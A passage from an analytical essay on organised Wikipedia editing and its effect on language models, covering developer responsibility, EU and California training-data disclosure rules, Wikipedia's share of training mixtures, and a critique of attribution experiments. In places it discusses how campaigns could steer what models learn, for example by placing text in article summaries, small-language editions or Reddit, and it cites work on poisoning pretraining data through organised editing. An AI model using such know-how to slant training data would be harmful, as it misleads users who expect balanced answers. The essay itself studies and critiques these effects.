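The Israeli-Palestinian conflict is a poor guide to most subjects, however, and people were fighting over it on Wikipedia long before chatbots existed. Some rivalry may even improve articles. Kharazian and colleagues cite research in which politically mixed teams of editors wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science than like-minded teams did, apparently because they argued for longer. This presumably works only if both sides edit the same article and neither can drive the other away. If a supermarket employee who has disclosed their job and an animal group's volunteer argued on a talk page about cage-free eggs, they might write a fairer passage than either would alone, but both might overlook other issues, such as warehouse pay.

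### Who writes about neglected subjects

People who object to organised editing need to explain who else would write about neglected subjects. One Wikipedia editor told the Columbia Journalism Review that people take up editing because they are "passionate about an issue" or about making knowledge free. Editors motivated by free knowledge have had 25 years to fill the gaps, but Klein notes that editors still routinely leave Native histories out of articles on American history, and that articles about academics of colour are more likely than others to be deleted. Where such a gap has narrowed, as in coverage of women biologists, an organised group did much of the writing.

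A rule that kept organised groups out would most affect those that work openly, because covert groups wouldn't disclose their involvement. Deleting Wikipedia's sentences about hens also wouldn't help the warehouse workers, who need someone to write about their pay. That will probably be someone who cares about it, perhaps a trade union.

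## The view that AI developers must answer for the effect

A third view is that AI developers must answer for the effect, whether or not organised editors improve Wikipedia, because developers decide how strongly the encyclopedia shapes a model. In the example of the hundred supermarket articles, editors together wrote three times as much about hens as about warehouse pay, perhaps without anyone intending it. A developer then trains a model on all 400 sentences, possibly several times, and offers it as a general source of answers. On this view, the developer is responsible for noticing if those answers give too much attention to hens.

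### Why the duty would fall on developers

An editor controls a sentence only until another editor changes it. The developer chooses the data mixture, which determines how often the model is trained on each sentence. If one company trains its model on Wikipedia once and another does so five times, the second model is trained on the egg passage five times as often, although no editor did anything different. The second company could hardly blame the editors for the effect of that repetition.

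Developers also have information that campaigners lack. They can search their training text for sentences about hens and pay, and question the finished model about both topics. They may not already know about a slant, because without the account names, 125 sentences from one group look unrelated. But they are in the best position to find out, which is a common reason for giving someone a duty to check.

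Developers also profit from text that volunteers wrote for free. That alone is a weak reason to hold developers responsible, because Wikipedia's licence permits commercial reuse and doesn't oblige anyone to check for balance. It is a better reason for developers to pay for the checking, since it would be odd to expect a volunteer who adds two sentences about eggs to fund tests of a chatbot.

After editors shorten an oversized Wikipedia passage, only the developer can correct a model already trained on it. The developer can adjust that model in post-training or change the training data mixture for the next one.

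If all this is right, the outcome can be wrong even when the campaigners are blameless. Someone who writes about hens has no duty to write about pay, and each of her sentences may belong in its article. But a chatbot user who asks whether a supermarket behaves responsibly loses out if the answer covers hens' cages and leaves out workers' pay. The user expected a rounded answer from the chatbot's developer, which chose the sources.

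The argument suits some campaigns better than others. The doctors who started WikiProject Medicine in 2004 weren't thinking of chatbots. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, however, recommend editing Wikipedia to influence language models, and people who intend an effect usually share responsibility for it, even if somebody else makes the final decision. They can reply that they mean to inform, and that a developer who dislikes the result can train differently. That defends their honesty, but they still share responsibility for the effect, without reducing the developer's.

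A duty to notice a tilt doesn't by itself oblige a developer to remove it. For example, a developer who found that biographies of women had multiplied since 2015 might rightly conclude that Wikipedia was correcting an earlier shortage.

### Who decides what counts as advocacy

A developer that accepts the duty and decides to give advocacy less weight must first define advocacy, and the need for a definition is a serious problem for the view.

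AI developers can't use an editor's motive to decide which text to discount, because the text doesn't reveal it. If they go by topic, they will discount every sentence on animal welfare, including those by editors with no cause to promote. If they go by organisation, they will also discount the work of Women in Red and the medical students. They could exempt those groups, but then a few employees would be deciding that biographies of women are a public service and sentences about hen welfare are propaganda, the kind of decision that Wikipedia's editors argue about in public.

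An editor who cuts the egg passage leaves a record, has to give a reason if someone objects, and may lose the argument. An engineer who halves the weight of the same passage doesn't have to explain it to anyone, and the person who wrote it will probably never find out and has no talk page to complain on. The engineer's decision also affects every user of the model at once. Because a handful of companies make the leading models, a few such decisions could outweigh thousands of discussions among editors.

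A policy of discounting advocacy could also serve a developer's own interests. If critics of an AI company organised to add sourced passages about lawsuits to its Wikipedia article, the policy would let the company tone down what its own model learns about it, even if every sentence were true. The policy might not apply at all to a publicist who gets flattering stories into the newspapers, because ordinary editors would add those stories to Wikipedia without any campaign.

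Lobbyists would target AI developers if developers had this power, as the ADL did when it asked them to give some of Wikipedia's content less priority. If companies grant requests like this, advocates will take their case to the companies' policy staff instead of Wikipedia's talk pages, and the causes with the best contacts will do best. Anyone who worries that Wikipedia rewards organisation should be more worried about this process, because it would also reward organisation but would happen in private.

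This objection is strong, but it doesn't show that developers can stay out of editorial decisions, because they already make them when they give Wikipedia extra weight, score web pages for quality or train an assistant on what to bring up unprompted. Leaving the three-to-one ratio alone is also a choice, though a company that does so can at least point to the public process that produced the text. The objection is therefore much stronger against secret, case-by-case judgements about causes than against rules that anyone can read.

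### General rules and targeted corrections

A developer could limit training to at most two passes over any source, or exclude web text less than six months old. Such a rule treats animal advocates, trade unions and publicists alike. The developer can publish it before knowing whom it will affect, and no employee has to decide how much attention a topic such as hen welfare deserves.

However, a general rule may not change the tilt. A model trained on five passes through Wikipedia processes 1,500 sentences about hens and 500 about pay, counting repeats. If the developer cuts the passes to two, the totals fall to 600 and 200, which is still three to one. Wikipedia then has less influence relative to other sources, which helps only if those sources are better balanced. The model is also trained less on a source that is good on many other subjects.

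A developer could do better with a targeted correction. If it sampled the hen sentences at a third of the normal rate, the model would train on sentences about hens and pay equally often, which matches the newspaper coverage in this example. But this correction is accurate only because the example stipulates what the newspapers covered. With real supermarkets, somebody has to choose the newspapers and count the stories, which reopens the argument about due weight. If the press had written about hens three times as often as pay, Wikipedia's weighting would have been right and the correction would introduce an error.

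Targeted corrections also go out of date. Suppose members of a trade union bring the coverage of pay up to 300 sentences. A developer that still samples the hen sentences at a third of the normal rate would then train its model on three sentences about pay for every one about hens.

General rules are the better default because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a cause. A targeted correction is easier to justify if the developer has measured the tilt against an outside standard and publishes both the measurement and the change. The developer could also add newspaper text about pay and leave the hen sentences alone, as Wikipedia's rules favour adding material over deleting it. With either approach, outsiders need to see what the developer did, and the law so far does little to help them.

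### What developers must disclose

Under the European Union's AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. For models released before the duty began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

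Companies must fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training. For text, they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They name each large public dataset and list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. Companies don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

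Wikipedia could easily be missing from a summary that follows these instructions. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the company used. For a company with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, and the English Wikipedia has only about five billion words. The definition uses the dataset's size after cleaning and doesn't mention repeats, so repeating the articles in training probably wouldn't lift Wikipedia over the threshold. If the articles came from Common Crawl, the company only has to name Common Crawl. If its own crawler collected them, wikipedia.org should appear in the list of domains, but with no figure beside it.

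Companies don't have to report text that a model retrieves while answering, although the Commission acknowledges that such text may significantly affect the answers. The Commission also recommends that companies tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain missing from the list. Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write, so presumably one of them could ask for this yes-or-no answer.

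The leading companies have disclosed even less than the template seems to require. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl, but gives only the types of domain the company crawled, such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, names Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face and mentions "text-based reference sites". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no dataset, and none of the three summaries contains the word "Wikipedia".

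Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries by early August 2026. According to their *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no company had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl didn't say which version. The template plainly calls for domain names, though the companies may have an argument for omitting them, since the Commission's notice describes the domain list as being in "summarised narrative form".

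A company can choose to reveal more. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summary for Bielik, a Polish model, mentions training text from the Silesian and Kashubian Wikipedias. They gave their highest marks to Apertus, a Swiss model. Their scoring treats optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of grades, Apertus has an A for transparency, while the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a C+ or a C.

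The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office may still insist on domain names, but the template gives it no basis for making companies publish Wikipedia's share. A proposal by Open Future (2024), a European think tank, would have come closer to this by requiring a weighted list of the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains for each type of data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing broad ranges over precise figures.

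California's law on training data, AB 2013, dates from 28 September 2024 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post documentation on their websites, and they must do so again before each new release or substantial change. The full text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve items that developers must cover in a "high-level summary", including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which may be a general range), and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data.

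The twelve items do not include a source's proportion of the training mixture, so a developer could name Wikipedia without revealing whether the model trained on it once or ten times. The law's text also sets no penalty. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept to broad descriptions in their first filings.

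An outsider therefore can't use the disclosures either law requires to work out Wikipedia's effective share, the fraction of all training tokens that come from Wikipedia, counting repeats. A company could publish this figure without revealing the rest of its mixture, but campaigners could then see which models their edits were most likely to affect.

Even then, readers couldn't tell from the number whether the model had learned more about hens than about pay. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that data transparency rules often fall short of their aims because policymakers have taken too little account of research on effective disclosure. A chatbot user might learn more from a published test of how often the model mentions each subject when asked about a supermarket.

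### What the Wikimedia Foundation asks for

In November 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation instead asked developers to credit Wikipedia's contributors in their products and to pay for large-scale access through Wikimedia Enterprise, its commercial data service, so that they would support the site and put less strain on its servers. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among the service's partners.

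These requests are more about what developers owe Wikipedia's volunteers than what they owe chatbot users. Credit helps users when an assistant retrieves an article, because a link can lead them to the egg passage, its sources and its history. Crediting a source is much harder when the model learned something in training, because training leaves no record in the model of which document it came from. The Foundation also earns money when AI companies use Wikipedia heavily, so it has little reason to press them to give the encyclopedia less weight.

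## How much weight Wikipedia carries in training

Developers often train on Wikipedia several times, but they now have so much other text that it makes up less than 2 percent of the largest training mixtures they have disclosed. It carries more weight than that in smaller languages and when a chatbot searches the web. Advocates who edit Wikipedia to reach chatbots, critics who fear a slanted encyclopedia and people who hold developers responsible all tend to assume that Wikipedia counts for a lot in training, which the published figures only partly support.

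### Effective share

A source's effective share of the training tokens counts repeats. If the source has $n$ tokens, and a training run makes $r$ passes over it and processes $T$ tokens in total, then

$$\text{effective share} = \frac{r \times n}{T}$$

Suppose a cleaned copy of the English Wikipedia has 4 billion tokens and a model is trained on 6 trillion tokens in total. Wikipedia then makes up about 0.067 percent of the training text if each article appears once, and about 0.5 percent if each appears eight times.

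"Heavily weighted" can mean that Wikipedia makes up a large share of the training text, counting repeats, or that the developer makes many passes over it. Two developers might each make three passes over Wikipedia, while one trains on ten times as much text in total. Both models would train on the supermarket's egg passage three times, but Wikipedia's share of the larger run would be one-tenth as large.

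Wikipedia's share also depends on whether documents or tokens are counted. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Wikipedia at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. By tokens, Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's pretraining was about 0.04 percent. The 0.067 percent figure matches the example above only by coincidence.

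### What developers have published

Wikipedia's reputation as a major source of training data probably comes partly from older models. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that Wikipedia made up 3 percent of the text GPT-3 saw in training, which included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. Gao, Biderman and colleagues included Wikipedia three times in *The Pile* (2020), a public dataset that many researchers used, and it made up about 1.5 percent of the total. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) used 20 language editions of Wikipedia for Meta's first LLaMA model, and these made up 4.5 percent of its training data.

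Four recent projects have published enough detail for a comparison:

- Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, trained the Comma models on openly licensed and public-domain text alone.
- Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released their full training data.
- *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.
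- Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, built models mainly for Japanese.

| Mixture | Training tokens | Passes over Wikipedia | Effective share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Brown and colleagues | 0.3 trillion | 3.4 | 3% | English |
| The Pile, Gao and colleagues | varies by model | 3 | 1.5% | English |
| LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues | 1.4 trillion | about 2.5 | 4.5% | 20 languages |
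| Comma v0.1-1T, Kandpal and colleagues | 1 trillion | 6 | 8.6% | English Wikipedia and its sister sites, with talk pages |
| Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues | 5.9 trillion | about 0.7 | 0.04% | English and Simple English, with Wikibooks |
| *K2-V2* | about 12 trillion | not stated | 0.9%, plus 0.9% for an extended version | 323 language subsets |
| LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues | 10.5 trillion | about 3.7 per copy | about 0.4% | Japanese, English, Korean and Chinese |

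The figures are for pretraining, and those for LLM-jp-4 are estimates. Liu and colleagues gave curated sources such as Wikipedia a sampling weight of 8, which amounts to about 2.3 passes in the first phase of pretraining. Multiplying each source's tokens by its weight gives about 21.9 trillion weighted tokens, but the models processed only 6.3 trillion, and $8 \times 6.3 / 21.9 \approx 2.3$. The second phase adds about 1.4 passes. The mixture lists two copies of the English Wikipedia, so the model may have trained about seven times on an article that appears in both.

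Comma's 8.6 percent is unusually high because Kandpal and colleagues excluded most of the web on copyright grounds, so Wikipedia makes up a larger share of the training data. They also kept Wikipedia's talk pages, which most models aren't trained on. If editors had argued over the egg passage there, Comma could have been trained on the argument as well as the resulting article text.

Olmo 3 is the clearest example of a model whose developers did not favour Wikipedia. They collected 9.3 trillion tokens and trained on 5.9 trillion, so sampling every source at the same rate would have meant about 0.64 passes over each. They made 0.68 passes over Wikipedia and Wikibooks, only slightly more, compared with about three over code and about four and a half over web pages on mathematics.

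These proportions came largely from experiments. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the answers to test questions, and then estimated which mixture would do best. The tests covered mathematics, code and general questions, so a developer who cared most about recall of obscure facts might have chosen more Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues also thought that small, valuable sources might do little in pretraining and were better saved for a later stage.

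K2-V2's extended version of Wikipedia takes each article and appends the opening summary of every article it links to. A sentence in the summary of a much-linked article can therefore appear in thousands of training documents, while a sentence further down usually appears only with its own article. A supermarket's egg pledge could have far more influence on training if it appeared in the article's summary rather than in a section on animal welfare. Campaigners would find it harder to keep the pledge in the summary, because Wikipedia's due weight policy leaves little room there for minor aspects of a subject.

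Some datasets have no separate Wikipedia source. Graf and colleagues note that FineWeb and DCLM, two widely used public datasets, come entirely from Common Crawl. A developer who used only one of these would get only the Wikipedia pages and copies that were crawled and passed filtering. Many known mixtures upweight Wikipedia, but it is too strong to say that all do.

### The leading closed models

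The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their training data mixtures, and the summaries the law requires do not give Wikipedia's share. OpenAI, for example, describes the public web datasets used for GPT-6 Astra as global, multilingual and filtered for quality.

Token counts still put a rough limit on Wikipedia's share of training text. OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-5.5. LLM-jp-4's larger copy of the English Wikipedia has 4.7 billion tokens, so it would take more than 60 passes to reach the 3 percent share that Wikipedia had in GPT-3. Developers have little reason to repeat it that often, since research cited by Ettinger and colleagues shows that returns diminish rapidly after a handful of repetitions. Ettinger and colleagues capped repetition of web pages at seven. Seven passes over the English Wikipedia would make up about a third of 1 percent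 of 10 trillion tokens.

This figure would be higher if it included other language editions and text that another model generated from Wikipedia articles. But the English Wikipedia probably makes up well under 1 percent of a leading model's pretraining, and a single campaign's sentences are a tiny part of that.

### Copies, filters and late training

The effective share of the Wikipedia source doesn't include Wikipedia text that enters the training data through other sources. Common Crawl supplied about 4.5 trillion tokens, or 76 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. If 0.1 percent of that text was quoted, paraphrased or copied from Wikipedia, it would add 4.5 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as the Wikipedia source itself. The true percentage could be higher or lower.

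Most of this text would probably be paraphrase or short quotation, because deduplication removes longer copies. Ettinger and colleagues found that 67 percent of their filtered web pages were exact duplicates of others, and they removed near-duplicates as well.

Some developers treat copying as a sign of quality. The K2-V2 team reduced each group of near-identical web pages to one page, then repeated that page according to the size of its group. A page with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and one with more than a thousand got a weight of 10. The team reasoned that good documents tend to persist on the web for years, though it found that the largest groups were mostly disclaimers and other boilerplate. Under this rule, a widely republished news story about the egg pledge could carry more weight than the Wikipedia passage based on it.

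Quality filters can also favour text that resembles Wikipedia. OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter partly on Wikipedia articles as examples of good writing. Meta trained LLaMA's filter to recognise pages like those that Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. Wikipedia therefore influenced which other pages these models trained on, although one campaign's citations would be far too few to change what a filter learned.

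Newer filters often use other examples. Olmo 3's classifier learned from chatbot conversations, instructions and ELI5, a collection of explanations that people wrote for a Reddit forum. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues had a language model score 450,000 web pages for educational value and trained a smaller model to score the rest. They dropped the lowest-scoring group, about half the text by tokens. A plain, informative encyclopedia-style article would presumably score well under either system, but so would a good tutorial.

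Developers also tend to save some of their best text for the end of training. The Comma models finished with a "cool-down" of about 38 billion tokens, 15 percent of which came from Wikipedia and its sister sites. Olmo 3 had a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training, and 3 percent of it, or 3 billion tokens, was synthetic question-and-answer text based on Wikipedia. That is more than the 2.5 billion tokens that came directly from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in all of pretraining.

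Text used late in training may have an outsized effect because less training follows that could overwrite it. But developers usually adjust the model's weights in smaller steps as training ends, so each late token changes the model less. Neither project measured how much its late Wikipedia text affected the model's knowledge or emphasis. Olmo 3's middle stage would give the egg passage extra weight only if the generated questions covered it.

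Developers can weight Wikipedia heavily and still train on an old copy. Olmo 3, released in 2025, was trained on a Wikipedia dump from March 2023 and web pages collected up to the end of 2024. However heavily its developers weighted Wikipedia, the model could have learned from it about the supermarket's egg pledge but not about the missed deadline.

### Smaller languages

Wikipedia matters more where developers have little other text. In the first phase of LLM-jp-4's pretraining, it made up about 0.4 percent of the English text but about 6 percent of the Korean. Both got the same sampling weight. The shares differ mainly because the English part contained trillions of tokens of web pages, while the Korean part had 48 billion. Wikipedia's share also depends on the developer's priorities, not only the language. Liu and colleagues collected Japanese text as broadly as they could, so Wikipedia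 made up only about 0.3 percent of it.

The imbalance is probably greater in K2-V2. Its developers filtered their main web collection for English, gathered Arabic separately, and relied on sources such as Wikipedia and European Parliament records for other languages. Those records end in 2012, the year before Croatia joined the European Union, so Wikipedia was probably the main source of Croatian that the developers deliberately included. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from late 2023, after the far-right administrators had lost control of the Croatian edition. If they had used a 2018 copy, the model might have learned much of its Croatian history from articles written under those administrators.

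An organised group therefore has a better chance of influencing a model in a small language, where fewer volunteers are likely to check its work. But the model may also draw on what it learned in English, which could dilute a slant in the smaller edition.

### Reddit and Stack Exchange

Other sites that anyone can contribute to sometimes make up more of the training data than Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues gave Reddit the same sampling weight as Wikipedia, but they had so much Reddit text that it made up about 3 percent of LLM-jp-4's first phase, more than seven times Wikipedia's share. In Olmo 3's middle stage, study questions based on Reddit made up 5.9 percent of the text, about twice as much as those based on Wikipedia. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 13.5 percent of Comma's main mixture, but it had a smaller share than Wikipedia in K2-V2 and LLM-jp-4.

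A group that wanted to influence models could post on Reddit, which has no site-wide equivalent of Wikipedia's rules on verifiability and due weight. Animal advocates who choose Wikipedia accept stricter review than they would face on Reddit, which supports the defenders' case. The difference in rules also means that a developer worried about organised advocacy should look well beyond Wikipedia.

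### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia

Wikipedia is much more prominent in retrieval. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared ordinary Google results with two AI systems and found that Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three. It appeared for 81 percent of queries in ordinary Google results, 49 percent in OpenAI's Search GPT and 28 percent in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some search results. By this measure, Wikipedia appeared less often in AI answers than in the search results they may replace.

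The rate also varied by subject, with Search GPT citing Wikipedia for 74 percent of music queries but only 35 percent of business queries. A question about a supermarket's egg policy would fall in the business group, which is less favourable to the campaign, although citations in a third of answers would still reach many people.

Studies that count citations instead of queries give lower figures. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Wikipedia was ChatGPT's top source but supplied only 3.2 percent of its citations. Part of the gap exists because an answer can cite several sites, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Search GPT cited a median of three sources, so one Wikipedia link in about half its answers would suggest that Wikipedia's share was nearer 16 percent. The two studies presumably differed in their questions, their versions of the product, or both.

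*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also ranks Wikipedia as the most cited single site across several AI search engines. Wikipedia received 15.2 percent of the citations to the 25 most cited sites, government sites together received 33 percent, and news organisations received very few. Wikipedia's high ranking helps a campaign whose facts come from newspapers, because a chatbot that rarely cites the original story may still cite the Wikipedia article that summarises it.

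Chinese systems relied on other platforms. Baidu's Wenxin took 20 percent of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, and ByteDance's Doubao took 13.6 percent from Toutiao, ByteDance's news service. An edit to Wikipedia would probably reach fewer of their users.

A citation count doesn't measure how much the model relied on the page. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting but equally plausible facts and varied only the source, using newspapers, government bodies and social media. This design can separate trust in a source from the appeal of what it reports. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Khan and colleagues (2026) found that models systematically prefer some named sources over others and that framing affects these preferences.

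Such preferences could give Wikipedia extra weight if models treat it as reliable, but these tests used sources named in the model's input. They are better evidence about retrieval than about pretraining, where the model may be trained on a paraphrase of the egg passage that doesn't mention Wikipedia.

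## Whether a small campaign changes a model

Wikipedia's share of the training text suggests how much a campaign could plausibly change a model, but it doesn't measure the change. Brazilek and colleagues tried to measure it by using the Pro-Animal Wikipedians' edits in three experiments on two small, publicly downloadable models from Meta's Llama family. They concluded that a small campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics those edits address".

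The three experiments show that a model trained on text about animal welfare gets better at predicting such text. None of them compared a model pretrained with the campaign's edits to one pretrained without them, so they don't show that the campaign has changed any model people use.

### Comparing gradients with TrackStar

For any piece of text, training software can calculate a gradient, which records how the model's penalty for mispredicting that text would change if each weight changed slightly. The software uses the gradient to decide which way to adjust the weights. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also improve the model's predictions on the other. A passage about a supermarket's cage-free pledge and a question about the supermarket's eggs would probably have fairly similar gradients.

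Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, turned this idea into a data attribution method called TrackStar. It scales down the parts of the gradient that are usually large, so that a few weights don't dominate. It then compresses billions of numbers into about 65,000 and plays down whatever most of the queries have in common, such as the phrasing of a question. If $G(d)$ and $G(q)$ are the processed gradients of a document and a query, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

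$$\text{score}(d,q)=\frac{G(d)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(d)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two texts push the model in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means their effects are unrelated.

Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. From the 31 articles with suitable sections, they took 36 campaign passages and paired each with a section of the same article that covered another subject, such as the company's history. They ranked all 72 sections for each of 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same companies and politicians. For example, one welfare query was about a supermarket's animal welfare policy, and one general query was about how many stores it had.

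Campaign passages filled 68 percent of the top five places for welfare queries and 52 percent for general ones. If topic made no difference, they would fill about half of those places. Length or better writing alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because it should have helped the passages on both sets of queries.

Still, 68 percent is not very high. All 80 queries and half the sections were about animal welfare, so a method that sorted perfectly by topic would have scored 100 percent. The reported odds of getting this result by chance, less than one in 10,000, are also hard to interpret, because the statistical test treats the 80 queries as separate pieces of evidence even though every ranking draws on the same 72 sections.

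TrackStar's individual scores are not very reliable either. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Bergson* describes the software library that Brazilek's team used, tested several attribution methods by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small older model, 400 times with different parts of the data removed. TrackStar's predictions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual results, where 1 would be perfect.

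A high score may also have little to do with the fact in question. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then checked whether three attribution methods could find those sentences. TrackStar did best on facts, but at most 35 percent of its ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. A passage could therefore score well on a query about a supermarket's hens because it names the supermarket or contains the phrase "animal welfare".

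TrackStar probably does more than match words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods and found that rankings based on gradients agreed only weakly with rankings based on shared words. Format can matter more than subject. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the same questions in different formats, such as true or false and multiple choice, and found almost no similarity between their gradients. Format probably doesn't explain the contrast Brazilek's team found, since their welfare and general queries were similar in form.

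A more basic limitation is that this experiment involved no training. TrackStar can score a passage that the model has never processed, such as one written after its training ended. Chang and colleagues searched the 365 million passages they had trained their model on, so any high-scoring passage had at least been part of its training. Brazilek's team didn't establish that Llama 3.1 had trained on any of the 72 sections.

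### Removing documents with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced MAGIC, a method that estimates how a model's loss on a query would change if a particular document had been left out of training. Retraining the model without the document would measure this directly, but it would take a separate training run for each document.

MAGIC instead gives each document $i$ a multiplier $w_i$, which scales its effect on training. A multiplier of 1 is normal and 0 leaves the document out. The software saves the state of the model during training, then works backwards from the model's final penalty on the query, $L_q$, to calculate how much a tiny change in each multiplier would have altered it. The predicted effect of removing a set of documents $S$ is then

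$$\Delta L_q \approx -\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial L_q}{\partial w_i}$$

If the derivative for the egg passage is negative, training on the passage lowered the penalty, so removing it should raise the penalty. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one calculation for a query gives predictions for every possible set of documents.

The formula assumes that effects add up linearly, which works best for small removals. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the fine-tuning data of a 2-billion-weight model, the predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of retraining, but they got worse as more data was removed. In the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues, MAGIC's correlation was 0.98, so it is far more reliable than TrackStar for the training run it examines.

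MAGIC needs saved states from throughout that run, and Meta has released only the finished Llama models, so Brazilek and colleagues couldn't use MAGIC to study Llama's pretraining. They instead fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, giving the finished model a little extra training on 118 campaign passages and 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a standard dataset of Wikipedia articles. They trained it on each passage once, four at a time, and repeated the process with the passages in five different random orders.

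In all five orders, the ten most influential texts for the welfare queries were campaign passages. For the general queries, four to six of the top ten were campaign passages, about as many as chance would produce. Campaign passages still had a small but statistically significant advantage on general queries in four of the five orders, so the paper's report of "no effect" on unrelated queries is slightly too strong. Their advantage on welfare queries was 6 to 30 times as large.

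The team also checked MAGIC's predictions against the actual results of leaving out five subsets of the texts, and reported a perfect rank correlation in all ten runs. The reported probability, less than 1 in $10^{23}$, can't be right if each check compared only five subsets, as it seems to have done. Five items have 120 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 tries. Ten perfect matches are still good evidence that MAGIC worked properly on these runs.

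A single passage had a small effect. On welfare queries, a campaign passage lowered the penalty by an average of 0.003 to 0.004 more than a control passage did. If that figure is per token, as is usual, it would raise a token's probability from 10 percent to about 10.03 or 10.04 percent. The passage was one of only 236 texts in the model's last stage of training.

Chang and colleagues paired each question with an answer and calculated the gradient from the answer alone. But the examples that Brazilek and colleagues print are questions or search phrases without answers, such as "Supermarket D animal welfare", so the penalty seems to measure how well the model predicts the wording of the query. Seven of the ten welfare queries they list contain the words "animal welfare". Passages about animal welfare should help a model predict that phrase more than random Wikipedia passages do.

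### The fine-tuning ablation

For the third experiment, an ablation, the team fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the campaign passages and another on the control passages. They then compared the two models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token at position $t$ in a text of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

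A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, unchanged | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on campaign passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on control passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's headline figure is a 32 percent improvement on welfare text, from 12.4 to 8.4. The baseline for that figure is the model trained on control passages, which had become slightly worse at welfare text than the unchanged model. Compared with the unchanged model, the improvement is 29 percent. Training on control passages improved predictions of control text by 26 percent, even though nobody had selected those passages to influence a model. Most of the effect seems to come from fine-tuning a small model on any narrow set of texts.

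The models appear to have been tested on the same passages they were trained on. The abstract calls the welfare text "held-out", which would mean that the model hadn't trained on it. But the methods section describes fine-tuning the models on the 118 campaign passages and the 118 control passages, then measuring how well each predicted "both text sets". If the passages are the same, some of the improvement comes from the model memorizing their exact wording.

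A test on new passages would probably still show some improvement, because the model could learn how such passages usually go. For example, a company pledges to phase out cages by a certain year, and a charity later criticises its progress. But the model may still be unable to say when a particular supermarket promised to go cage-free.

### What the comparisons leave out

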